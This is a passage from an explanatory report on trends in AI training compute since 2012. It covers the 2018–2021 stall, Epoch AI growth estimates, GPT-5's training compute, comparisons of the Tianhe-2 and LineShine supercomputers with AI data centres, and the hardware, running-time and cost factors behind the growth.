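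Another weakness of the series is that it ended with game-playing systems. Between 2009 and 2022, the compute used by vision systems doubled every 6.0 months, and that used by language systems every 4.8 months. For the 13 game-playing systems, the range of estimated growth rates was so wide that Sevilla and colleagues could not rule out a decline.

### The stall from 2018 to 2021

The slowdown first appeared in the record for the largest single run. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, added newer experiments to OpenAI's chart. The record had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once in the following three years. Lyzhov estimated that the largest run of 2020, which trained OpenAI's language model GPT-3, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. In the data Sevilla and colleagues later collected, GPT-3 did not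 pass AlphaGo Zero, whose record stood until August 2021.

Lyzhov calculated that staying on the trend in 2021 would have required about 100 times GPT-3's compute, at a cost of $0.2 to $1.5 billion. This estimate is probably too low, because compute doubling every 3.4 months from AlphaGo Zero would have reached more than 2,000 times GPT-3's by April 2021.

The finding depended partly on a disputed estimate for AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II. An earlier calculation assumed that 600 versions of the program each trained for 14 days on 16 of Google's TPU chips. That gave 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to keep the record roughly on trend. Lyzhov argued that the versions had trained one after another, took new figures from DeepMind's later paper, and arrived at 2 × 10^23. A reader then pointed out that Lyzhov had confused chips with the boards that hold several of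 them, and correcting this lowered the figure to 6 × 10^22. The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 40, even though DeepMind had published a description of the training.

Sevilla and colleagues proposed several reasons why growth in the largest systems had slowed. A worldwide chip shortage began in 2020, and graphics cards in Germany and Austria sold for up to three times their list price in 2021. Splitting a huge model across many chips required specialised engineering teams. Budgets may have reached their limits, and companies may have trained larger models without publishing them. Epoch AI later suggested another reason, though it was not confident in it. Early deep learning experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could expand them quickly, but runs beyond about 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters.

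The amount of compute AlphaGo Zero used probably explains most of the stall in the record. Few other projects needed to simulate games on that scale, so it set a record that language models took years to reach. During those years, ordinary systems kept doubling their compute every 4.2 months.

### Growth since 2020

In May 2024 Epoch AI repeated the 2022 analysis with three times as many compute estimates. It also defined frontier models more simply, as those among the ten largest by training compute at release, which makes the trend less sensitive to single outliers.

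| Models | Period | Growth per year (90% range) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× (3.7–4.6) | 5.9 months |
| Frontier models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× (4.9–5.7) | 5.0 months |
| Frontier models, without the two largest AlphaGo programs | About 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× (3.6–4.9) | 5.8 months |
| Frontier models, with them | About 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3× (2.8–4.1) | 7.0 months |
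| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× (7.4–12.2) | 3.7 months |
| Ten largest language models | About mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× (3.1–7.3) | 5.2 months |

Language models had the fastest growth because they started far below the frontier. After they reached it, around the time of GPT-3, their growth slowed to about the general rate. Including the two largest AlphaGo programs, Master and Zero, makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards. Epoch AI summarized the evidence as growth of 4 to 5 times a year. The computing power used to train the largest models had grown about fivefold a year at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind and about sevenfold at Meta, though these estimates have wide ranges.

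Epoch AI tested its growth rate of 4 to 5 times a year by extrapolating from GPT-3, which used 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020. The extrapolation gives 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP for March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10^25. For December 2023, when Google released Gemini Ultra, the extrapolation gives 4 to 8 × 10^25, and the estimate is 5 × 10^25. Both estimates fall within the predicted ranges, but Epoch AI had derived the growth rate partly from those same models. With only data from before GPT-3, it would have had to choose between the rate for notable models, 3.2 times a year, and the rate for frontier models, 6.9 times a year.

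More recent figures are similar. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* put growth in compute for notable models at 4.4 times a year since 2010. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, puts growth for frontier language models at 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% range of 4 to 6 times. According to the dashboard, compute among the five largest models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. At 5 times a year, that growth would take only 5.7 years, so the trend probably rests on few models from 2026, if any.

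In the second half of 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that the training took 246 million hours of H100 time and cost $490 million. It based these estimates on what it knew about the previous model, Grok 3, and on assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up its training. It warned that xAI's public statements were often vague and that the uncertainty was significant.

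The two estimates for Grok 4, 246 million H100-hours and 5 × 10^26 FLOP, are compatible, but they suggest that xAI either trained very efficiently or used 8-bit numbers for at least part of the run. At full 16-bit speed, that many H100-hours would supply almost 9 × 10^26 FLOP, which implies a utilisation of 57%, above the usual 30 to 50%. With 8-bit numbers, which H100s process twice as fast, the utilisation would be about 29%.

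Larger runs have probably taken place since. A company that used 200,000 H100s for three months at 40% of their maximum 8-bit speed would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations. Some outside observers have reasoned this way to estimate that the largest models of 2026 took around 10^27 FLOP to train. These estimates start from a guess about how many chips a company could spare, so they are much weaker evidence than even the estimate for Grok 4.

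### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Each previous generation of OpenAI's GPT models had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. If GPT-5 had followed that pattern, it would have needed about 10^27 FLOP.

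The main reason was that developers had found a better use for compute in reinforcement learning, which they began to expand in late 2024. Scaling up this later stage of training could improve a model at least as much as scaling up pre-training by the same factor, and it cost little because so little had been spent on it before. Epoch AI estimated very roughly that the new methods could match a model's earlier performance with a tenth of the pre-training. In its illustration, a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training could be replaced by one with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of later training.

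That explains how OpenAI could use less compute. It could also have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 and made a still better model, but according to Epoch AI, it lacked the time. Reinforcement learning on a larger model needs carefully designed training tasks and more experiments, each slower and more expensive. Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023, so OpenAI trained a smaller model as far as it could and released that.

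Chips were also in short supply. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 graphics cards at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them. Such a run could have occupied around half of the company's chips for three months, while it also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments. The article relies heavily on Epoch AI's analysis, so it does not independently confirm Epoch's findings.

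The fall in compute applies only to the final training run. Epoch AI thought that OpenAI had probably spent more compute on developing GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5 once experiments were included. It also expected the fall to be temporary, because developers were expanding reinforcement learning so fast, by one estimate tenfold every four months, that it would soon take up a large share of training compute. Further growth would then require larger runs, and Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. The researcher You did not expect another pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027.

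GPT-5 was an extreme case of a wider change: the largest models were no longer clearly the best. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, whereas growth of 5 times a year would have meant a 56-fold increase. Models that used far more, such as Grok 4, weren't clearly better than smaller rivals. A trend fitted to the largest models therefore shows how much compute a few companies chose to use, and since 2023 it has matched the models people consider the most capable much less closely.

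### How secrecy weakens the recent series

In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had used more than 10^25 FLOP. It graded nine of the estimates as highly precise, none of them for models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It graded another 14 as low precision and 10 as speculative, and gave no figure for eight of the 10 speculative models. A further 22 models might have passed the threshold.

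Whether training compute fell from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 depends on which estimate for GPT-4.5 is used. Epoch AI's list put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a figure Epoch inferred from test scores. *Power & grid demand*, a website that republishes Epoch AI's data, lists about 4 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-4.5 and about 6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. If the lower figure for GPT-4.5 were right, the two models would have used about the same amount of compute.

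Cost estimates favour the higher figure. Epoch AI used $200 million as the cost of GPT-4.5 in its illustration, but also suggested that the model might have cost only slightly less than Grok 4. At Grok 4's cost per operation, that range would pay for roughly 2 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP. This evidence is still indirect, and it comes from the same institute.

The fitted trend can also come out too low if a company trains a record-breaking model and publishes nothing that would allow an estimate of its compute. At fivefold annual growth from Grok 4, the record would have reached about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026. The absence of any such estimate could mean that growth has slowed or that companies have disclosed less, and the published estimates are not enough to tell which. Missing estimates also make some forecasts hard to test. Grok 3 became the first notable model above 10^26 FLOP in February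 2025, and Epoch AI projected that there would be about 30 by the start of 2027, but it can count only models whose compute it can estimate.

### Checking the trends against Grok 4

Between AlexNet in September 2012 and Grok 4 in July 2025, training compute doubled every 5.1 months on average. AlexNet used about 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP and Grok 4 about 5 × 10^26, a billion-fold increase, or 30 doublings in 154 months. Even if the estimate for Grok 4 is wrong by a factor of three, the doubling time is still between 4.9 and 5.4 months.

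Compute doubled every 3.3 months from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, but only every 8 months from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4. The doubling time is 5.8 months if the second period starts instead at GPT-3, which was much closer to the general trend of its time than AlphaGo Zero was.

Grok 4 also offers a test of the older trends. The table continues each of them to July 2025.

| Trend | Starting point | Result for July 2025 (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4 |
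|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, doubling every 3.4 months | AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 3 × 10^31 | About 50,000 times too high |
| Sevilla and colleagues, very large systems, doubling every 9.9 months | End of the fitted line, February 2022 | 1.4 × 10^25 | About 35 times too low |
| Epoch AI, 4 times a year | GPT-3, May 2020 | 4 × 10^26 | Slightly too low |
| Epoch AI, 5 times a year | GPT-3, May 2020 | 1.2 × 10^27 | About 2.5 times too high |

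At Grok 4's cost per operation, a training run that kept up with OpenAI's trend would have cost more than $25 trillion. OpenAI did not predict that the trend would last this long. In 2018, it wrote that growth might continue for "several more years", that cost would eventually limit it, and that past trends could not show when it would end.

The AlphaGo programs skewed the first two trends in opposite directions. They came at the end of the 2018 series and made its line too steep, but they came near the beginning of the 2022 series of very large systems and made that line too flat. GPT-4 passed the level in the second row more than two years early. Epoch AI's rates did much better, but the test was easier because Epoch AI had fitted the rates to data up to May 2024. Only the last 14 months were a real forecast, and Grok 4 is the only model in this check from those months.

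## Tianhe-2 and other supercomputers compared with training runs

Training compute grew about a billionfold between AlexNet in 2012 and Grok 4 in 2025, while the record for the fastest supercomputer on public lists rose only about 65-fold between 2013 and 2026. Much of the difference arose because early experiments used so little of the existing hardware. Experiments cannot outgrow the machines that run them forever. China's Tianhe-2 is a useful comparison because it was the fastest listed machine just as deep learning took off. Writers on AI have also used it as a baseline to estimate how long a computer would need to repeat the work of evolution.

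### Tianhe-2 and the American export refusal

China's National University of Defense Technology built Tianhe-2 ("Milky Way 2") with the Chinese company Inspur. About 1,300 scientists and engineers worked on it, and it cost 2.4 billion yuan ($390 million). It was running by June 2013, two years ahead of schedule, though it was still being tested at the university. Its permanent home was the National Supercomputer Center in Guangzhou. The university intended it for simulation, data analysis and government security work.

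Tianhe-2 had 16,000 nodes, each a computer with its own processors and memory. Each node contained two ordinary Intel Xeon processors and three Intel Xeon Phi coprocessors, which had many simple cores and handled the heavy arithmetic, much as a graphics card does. In total, the machine had 32,000 processors and 48,000 coprocessors, linked by a network that the university had designed.

Tianhe-2's theoretical top speed was 54.9 petaflop/s. On Linpack, the benchmark used to rank the TOP500 supercomputers, it reached 33.86 petaflop/s, or 62% of that. Titan, the American machine in second place, reached 17.59 petaflop/s. Tianhe-2 drew 17.6 megawatts at full load, or 24 megawatts with cooling. The TOP500 comes out every June and November, and Tianhe-2 led six lists in a row, from June 2013 to November 2015.

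Sun Yat-sen University and the Guangzhou authorities planned to double Tianhe-2's capacity with more Intel chips, but in 2015 the US government refused Intel an export licence. The National University of Defense Technology then replaced the Xeon Phis with its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000. The upgraded machine, Tianhe-2A, reached 61.4 petaflop/s in 2018, nearly double the original score but only enough for fourth place. The refusal delayed the upgrade by about three years, but China kept the record because Sunway TaihuLight, a machine with Chinese processors, took first place in June 2016 at 93 petaflop/s.

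### From Tianhe-2 to LineShine

American and Japanese machines held the record from 2018 until June 2026, when LineShine, a Chinese machine new to the TOP500 list, took first place with 2.198 exaflop/s (TOP500, *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*, 2026). LineShine is at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen. It was still first in November 2026, when the top ten had not changed and only 27 of the 500 systems were new, the fewest ever (TOP500, 2026).

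LineShine's score is 65 times Tianhe-2's, which is six doublings in 13 years, or one every 26 months. The long-run rate was slightly faster. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that the speed of the leading TOP500 machine grew 1.45-fold a year between 1994 and 2023, or doubled every 22 months.

Public supercomputers have become faster since Tianhe-2 mainly because chips became more energy efficient. Tianhe-2 performed about 1.9 billion operations per second for each watt, and LineShine performs 52 billion, 27 times as many. LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts, only 2.4 times as much as Tianhe-2, so the machines are still of roughly the same order of size.

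The list probably misses some of the fastest machines. Taking part is voluntary, and a Linpack run takes up hours of computer and engineer time that a company could sell or use. Chinese owners stopped submitting systems in 2022, which Pilz and colleagues think was probably to avoid scrutiny and American sanctions. They count Sunway OceanLight, a Chinese machine about which little is public, as the fastest system for AI in mid-2021. The list is therefore a lower limit on what existed and a poor guide to what companies own.

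### What Linpack measures

Linpack has the computer solve a very large set of linear equations. The program uses each equation in turn to remove one unknown from all the equations after it, until the last contains a single unknown, and then works backwards through the rest to find the other unknowns. For n equations with n unknowns, this takes about two thirds of n³ operations. The score is that number divided by the time taken.

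*Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives the size of LineShine's run as 37.6 million equations. Solving them takes 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, about a fifth of the computation used for AlphaGo Zero, and four and a half hours at 2.198 exaflop/s. The equations fill 11.3 million gigabytes, most of the machine's memory. Operators choose large problems because the arithmetic grows with the cube of the number of equations and the data only with its square, so the chips can do more calculations for each number they fetch. LineShine reached 80% of its theoretical speed this way, compared with the 30 to 50% typical of large training runs.

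Linpack also requires 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations often need but neural networks do not. For a long time this made little difference, since a machine that was fast at one precision was fast at the others. Then chip makers added special circuits for low-precision matrix arithmetic. Pilz and colleagues compare Microsoft's Eagle, which contains Nvidia H100 chips, with Japan's Fugaku, which has no such accelerators. Eagle's Linpack score is only about 1.3 times Fugaku's, but its theoretical speed with 8-bit numbers is nearly seven times as high.

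LineShine has the same weakness. Each of its 22,680 nodes has two processors with 304 cores apiece, and the matrix circuits are inside the cores rather than in separate accelerators. Dongarra puts the machine's theoretical speed at 2.7 exaflop/s for 64-bit numbers and 11 exaflop/s for 16-bit numbers, only four times as fast. An H100 is about 15 times as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 64-bit numbers.

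Two other benchmarks show this. HPL-MxP solves the same type of equations mostly in low precision and then refines the answer to 64-bit accuracy. HPCG imitates programs that spend most of their time fetching scattered data from memory. The table gives the results, in petaflop/s, that TOP500 published in June 2026 for the four fastest machines on Linpack.

| Machine | Linpack | HPL-MxP | HPCG |
|---|---|---|---|
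| LineShine (China) | 2,198 | 7,920 | 22.0 |
| El Capitan (US) | 1,809 | 16,700 | 17.4 |
| Frontier (US) | 1,353 | 11,400 | 14.1 |
| Aurora (US) | 1,012 | 11,600 | 5.6 |

In mixed precision LineShine drops to fourth, with less than half El Capitan's speed. It comes first again on HPCG, but at only 1% of its Linpack score, because the processors spend most of their time waiting for data. Training makes demands on hardware somewhere between those of Linpack and HPCG. Most of its arithmetic is large matrix multiplications, which suit machines that do well on Linpack, but the chips must also fetch parameters from memory and exchange gradients after every batch. No single benchmark in the table measures that combination.

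### Attempts to train networks on supercomputers

Researchers have trained networks on several supercomputers that once ranked as the world's fastest, and the results depended heavily on software. In 2017 a group at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which ran Titan, published a method for evolving network designs by trial and selection, and scaled it to 18,000 of Titan's nodes. The nodes trained separate networks and exchanged little data, much as in Google's neural architecture search.

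Training a single network on a whole machine is harder. In 2018 a team led by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and Nvidia did it on Summit, Titan's successor, with a network that learned to outline storms in climate data. The training run sustained about 1 exaflop/s in 16-bit arithmetic on 27,360 graphics cards. This was roughly seven times Summit's Linpack score, but only 29% of its theoretical 16-bit speed. Summit suited the work because its cards were Nvidia V100s, the same model that many AI companies were buying.

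Chinese researchers who trained AlexNet, VGG and similar networks on a prototype of Tianhe-3, Tianhe-2's planned successor, had to change how gradients were exchanged to suit the prototype's processors. Tianhe-2 also had a reputation for being hard to program. Chi Xuebin, deputy director of China's Computer Network and Information Centre, said in 2014 that some users would take years, or even a decade, to write the code they needed.

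LineShine has better software, including support for PyTorch, the most common toolkit for deep learning, so researchers can move existing programs to it. But programs can still lose much of the machine's speed if they aren't adapted to its chip. When LineShine's engineers rewrote the attention step of transformers to suit the chip's matrix circuits and memory, that step ran 13.6 times faster on average than the best earlier version, according to Dongarra. Researchers already use LineShine to train networks with about a billion parameters to predict the forces between atoms. Those networks are large for materials science, but Llama 3.1 405B has about 400 times as many parameters.

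### How long famous training runs would take

Dividing a training run's compute by a machine's Linpack speed gives a rough idea of the run's size. The table shows the results for Tianhe-2 and LineShine.

| System | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on Tianhe-2 | Time on LineShine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 4.7 × 10^17 | 14 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| Neural architecture search (2016) | 1.9 × 10^21 | 16 hours | 14 minutes |
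| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | 1.6 × 10^23 | 55 days | 20 hours |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | 100 days | 38 hours |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 20 years | 110 days |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 470 years | 7 years |

OpenAI also estimated AlexNet's training compute from hardware and training time, which would raise the time needed on Tianhe-2 to 15 seconds. The compute estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are much less certain. If the Grok 4 estimate is too high or too low by up to a factor of three, its training run could take Tianhe-2 from about 160 to 1,400 years.

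These times assume that a training run can use the whole machine as efficiently as Linpack does, which is impossible for AlexNet. Its creators adjusted the parameters after every batch of 128 images, so training took about 844,000 adjustments, one after another. To finish in 14 seconds, Tianhe-2 would have had to complete each adjustment in about 16 microseconds. It also had far more coprocessors than there were images in a batch, so most would have been idle.

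The connections between nodes would also have been too slow. The gradients for AlexNet's 60 million parameters take up 240 megabytes in 32-bit numbers. Even a LineShine node, which can exchange 1.6 terabits per second, would need 1.2 milliseconds to send that much. If every node held a full copy of AlexNet, these exchanges would take about 17 minutes over the whole training run, compared with 0.2 seconds for the arithmetic. Larger batches would reduce the number of exchanges, but only up to the critical batch size.

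Large models fit large machines better, because each adjustment involves much more arithmetic and can use many more examples. Their problem on Tianhe-2 would instead have been memory, since each coprocessor had only 8 gigabytes. Llama 3.1 405B's parameters take up 810 gigabytes in 16-bit form, so a single copy would have filled about 100 coprocessors, with no room left for gradients or intermediate results. The coprocessors would then have had to pass data to one another at every layer.

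The choice of precision biases the estimates in the opposite direction. Tianhe-2 could do 32-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 64-bit, for a theoretical speed of about 110 petaflop/s. At the 33% utilisation that OpenAI assumed for graphics cards, training would have run at about 36 petaflop/s, very close to the Linpack score. The table is therefore reasonable for Tianhe-2 if its programmers could have matched what others achieved on graphics cards, which is doubtful. It is too pessimistic for LineShine, which would need about three and a half years to train Grok 4, rather than seven, at 40% of its 16-bit speed.

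The table also counts only one training run for each system, on a machine with no other users. Many scientific projects share the time on public supercomputers, and a developer would need extra time for trial runs.

### AI data centres overtake public supercomputers

Pilz and colleagues collected data on 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. They included only systems that had chips suited to AI and at least 1% of the speed of the leading system at the time they opened. Among systems that ranked in the ten fastest when they opened, 16-bit speed grew 2.5-fold a year (90% range: 2.4 to 2.7), doubling every nine months. The number of chips and the speed of each chip contributed equally, both growing 1.6-fold a year.

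The 1.45-fold growth of the TOP500 record is not quite comparable with the growth of AI supercomputers, because the first is measured in 64-bit arithmetic and the second in 16-bit. Part of the gap arose because chips improved mainly at low precision, and the rest came from building bigger systems. Power demand for the leading AI supercomputers doubled every year, while their energy efficiency rose 1.34-fold a year. From Tianhe-2 to LineShine, efficiency rose by a similar 1.29-fold a year. Public and private machines thus became more efficient at roughly the same pace, but the companies also kept paying for more power and more chips.

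Governments still owned the leading machines at the start of the period. Summit was the fastest in 2019, with 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, and Oak Ridge's Frontier led in 2022 and 2023. By March 2025 the fastest was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which had 200,000 Nvidia chips and 57 times Summit's speed. El Capitan, the fastest public machine, had 22% of Colossus's speed. Companies' share of the total computing power in the dataset rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025.

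The dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, so adding one large system could change the shares noticeably. But the true shift towards companies was probably larger, because governments disclose their machines more readily than companies do.

By Pilz and colleagues' extrapolation, the leading system would have equalled about 500,000 H100s in June 2026. Actual growth was faster. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta sites each held the record for a time. In mid-2026 it passed to Colossus 2, also in Memphis and owned by the company now called SpaceXAI.

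Epoch AI has published two sizes for Colossus 2. Its dashboard of 5 November 2026 gives 1.5 million H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses the speed of any mixture of chips as a number of H100s. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a page about the site last updated in August, gives 1.1 million, with 946 megawatts of power for the computing equipment. The lower figure looks more reliable. At every stage of construction on that page, each H100-equivalent needs about 850 watts, so 1.5 million would need nearly 1,300 megawatts, but Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated a day after the dashboard, still lists 946. That ranking puts an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, slightly ahead, at 1,037 megawatts. By either estimate, Colossus 2 is at least double the extrapolated value, although a data centre is not quite the same as a supercomputer. Anthropic and the software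 company Cursor also use the site, and the chips need not all work on one training run.

At the lower estimate, Colossus 2 can perform 2.2 × 10^21 8-bit operations per second. Using the whole site at 40% of that speed, SpaceXAI could repeat the training of Grok 4 in about a week.

LineShine, the world's leading machine on Linpack, has a theoretical 16-bit speed equal to that of about 11,000 H100s, or 1% of Colossus 2. It is not among the largest AI systems in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment and estimates of chip sales to put Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is several times LineShine's capacity and about 7% of Colossus 2's. This supports the experts who told The Express Tribune (2026) that LineShine's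 first place may reflect Beijing's wish to show self-sufficiency more than its position in AI.

### How experiments could outgrow their machines

AlexNet's two graphics cards averaged about 10^12 operations per second over five and a half days of training. Titan, which took first place on the TOP500 two months after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, was nearly 18,000 times as fast on Linpack. Five years later DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero for about 40 days at an average of about 46 petaflop/s. TaihuLight, then the fastest listed machine, was only twice as fast.

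Between the two experiments, the average speed of training rose about 47,000-fold, while the Linpack record rose 5-fold. The remaining factor of about 9,000 came from using a larger share of the world's existing computing power. These figures mix numerical precisions, and Google could spread work over many machines in its own data centres, so they are not exact shares of one computer. But the gap in 2012 was too large for any reasonable correction to remove.

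This growth could happen only once. A laboratory that uses two graphics cards can move to 200 within a year by buying or renting cards that manufacturers already sell, but a laboratory that uses most of a large data centre has to wait for a larger one. Epoch AI thought that developers began to need large dedicated clusters for runs above 10^22 FLOP. A run of that size would have occupied Tianhe-2 for only about three and a half days. The largest experiments had passed that size by 2017, and their growth slowed soon afterwards.

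Since then the largest training runs have grown roughly in step with the machines. Pilz and colleagues calculated the computing speed that each of the largest runs needed, assuming 40% utilisation, and compared it with the speed of the largest systems that companies owned. From 2019 to 2025 those systems were consistently about ten times as fast as the runs required. The required speed grew 3.4-fold a year and the systems' speed 3.0-fold, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Companies needed part of the tenfold margin for serving customers and for the experiments that precede a final run, which the calculation left out.

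## Chips, running time and money behind the growth

A developer can increase the compute of a training run by using more chips, choosing faster ones, keeping them busier or running them for longer. The four quantities multiply:

training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation × running time

The hardware method estimates a training run's compute by multiplying the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip, the running time and the share of peak speed actually achieved. Multiplying the yearly growth of these four factors likewise gives the yearly growth of compute. A company that doubles its chips and trains for 50% longer gets three times the compute, if the other two factors stay the same.

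### Which factor has grown most

Epoch AI measured three of the factors for models that were among the ten largest at release, starting in 2018. Because the factors multiply, the shares in the last column are based on their logarithms.

| Factor | Growth per year (80% range) | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× (1.50–1.91) | 40% |
| Running time | 1.53× (1.37–1.71) | 33% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41× (1.36–1.48) | 27% |

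The three growth rates multiply to about 3.6 per year, while training compute grew by a factor of about 4.2 per year. Much of the gap comes from missing data, since developers often disclose one factor and not another. For models with all three factors known, the product of the factors grew by a factor of 4.3 per year.

Utilisation, the share of the chips' top speed that training actually achieves, added little to the growth. Epoch AI had estimates for only 22 models, and utilisation among them rose about 1.1-fold a year, with a 90% range that includes no growth. It also cannot exceed 100%, so a developer who already gets 40% can gain at most another factor of 2.5.

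The often-quoted growth of 5 times a year describes the five largest language models since 2020, whose running time grew about 1.4-fold a year. The other factors together therefore grew about 3.6-fold a year, close to the 3.4-fold yearly growth in required computing speed that Pilz and colleagues calculated for the largest runs. If speed per chip grew 1.4-fold a year and utilisation barely changed, the number of chips must have grown about 2.5-fold a year, which would account for more than half of the growth. This estimate is rough because it absorbs any error in the other factors. But it is consistent with Epoch AI's analysis of growth since 2018, in which the share due to chip numbers rises from 40% to 48% when only the five largest models are included.

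More and faster chips have greatly reduced the time needed to repeat old training runs. Training GPT-3 took about two weeks in 2020, and Epoch AI calculates that xAI's Colossus could do it in under two hours.

### Why chips became faster

Smaller transistors let manufacturers fit more arithmetic circuits on a chip. Lower numerical precision makes each circuit smaller, because a multiplier combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other. Halving the number of digits shrinks the multiplier to roughly a quarter of its size and halves the data the chip must move. Matrix units carry out a whole block of multiply-adds at once, which saves the time and energy of fetching numbers and instructions for each step.

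Published growth rates count these gains differently. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) tracks speed at 32-bit precision, so it omits most of the benefit of the faster formats developers now use for training. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), Cottier, Rahman and colleagues used a similar 32-bit trend, in which price-performance improves about 1.38-fold a year. They noted that lower precision and matrix units would add one-time gains, but did not estimate them. The gains from lower precision are one-time because developers can move from 32 bits to 16, and then to 8 or 4, but not much further.

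Nvidia's H100 is 15 times as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 64-bit numbers. Halving the precision twice would normally make a chip four times as fast, so the remaining factor of nearly four reflects how heavily Nvidia designed its matrix units for low precision. The timing of such design changes also affects measured trends. Epoch AI's growth rate for speed per chip is 1.4-fold a year when measured from 2018 but 1.6-fold when measured from 2017. Nvidia introduced its first chip with matrix units in 2017, which may explain some of the difference.

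A newer measure from Epoch AI removes the ordinary gain from lower precision by multiplying a chip's top speed by the number of bits in each number. A chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long therefore gets the same score. By this measure, performance per dollar, averaged over all the AI chips sold in a quarter, grew 1.49-fold a year from 2023 to 2025 (90% range 1.36 to 1.66). Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit training would about double the number of operations per dollar on top of that growth.

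Price-performance grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most spending went on H100s and similar chips, and then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation. A trend fitted to one such jump could easily mislead, but a longer comparison gives the same rate. Blackwell's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and performs about 200 times as well. Performance per dollar therefore improved 37-fold in roughly nine years, or 1.49-fold a year.

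The performance a dollar buys also depends on the buyer. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e gave 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia's GB300 gave 2.3 times as much as the H100. Epoch AI priced Google's chip at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's large profit margin. Google avoids that margin by using its own chips, but a customer who rents a TPU from Google also pays Google's margin.

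### Why runs longer than nine months lose

Running the same chips for longer is the simplest way to get more compute, since it needs no new hardware. It becomes a poor choice when the developer could have waited and started with better chips and methods.

A developer who wants the best possible model by a fixed date must choose when to start training. Epoch AI assumes that each year better methods make each operation three times as useful and hardware provides 1.35 times as much computation per dollar. A dollar therefore buys 4.05 times as much effective computation after a year's wait, or about 12% more after a month's. Starting a month earlier adds a month of computation but gives up that 12% for the entire run. The extra month adds a third to a run that would otherwise take three months, which easily outweighs the loss, but only 8% to a twelve-month run, so in that case the developer does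 better to wait.

In symbols, a run of T years that ends on the fixed date yields useful training in proportion to

T × 4.05^(−T)

This is greatest when T = 1 ÷ ln 4.05 = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. The table applies the formula to other lengths.

| Length of run | Useful training, compared with the best length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
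| 18 months | 70% |
| 24 months | 46% |

A six-month run falls only 6% short of the peak and frees the chips for other work more than two months sooner, so developers may have good reason to stop lengthening their runs well before nine months.

Epoch AI's 90% range for the best length of a training run is 6.1 to 14.2 months, and the main uncertainty is how fast methods improve. The formula gives 12 months if they improve twofold a year and less than 6 if they improve sixfold. The calculation also assumes that the developer cannot adopt better methods during the run. Epoch AI left growing budgets out of its main estimate because it thinks developers can, with some engineering effort, add newly bought chips to a run already under way. If they could not, developers who waited could also start with a larger cluster. In that case, with hardware budgets growing 2.5-fold a year, the rate Cottier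 and colleagues found for the purchase cost of training hardware, the best length would fall to about five months.

On current trends, the largest runs will reach the limit on running time around May 2027, though the 90% range is August 2025 to September 2029. If running time then stops growing and nothing else changes, growth in training compute will slow from 5 times a year to about 3.6 times. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster, by building bigger clusters or spreading one run over several sites, as far as power, chip supply and finance allow.

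### What a training run costs

Training costs grow more slowly than training compute because each dollar buys more computation every year:

growth in cost ≈ growth in compute ÷ growth in price-performance

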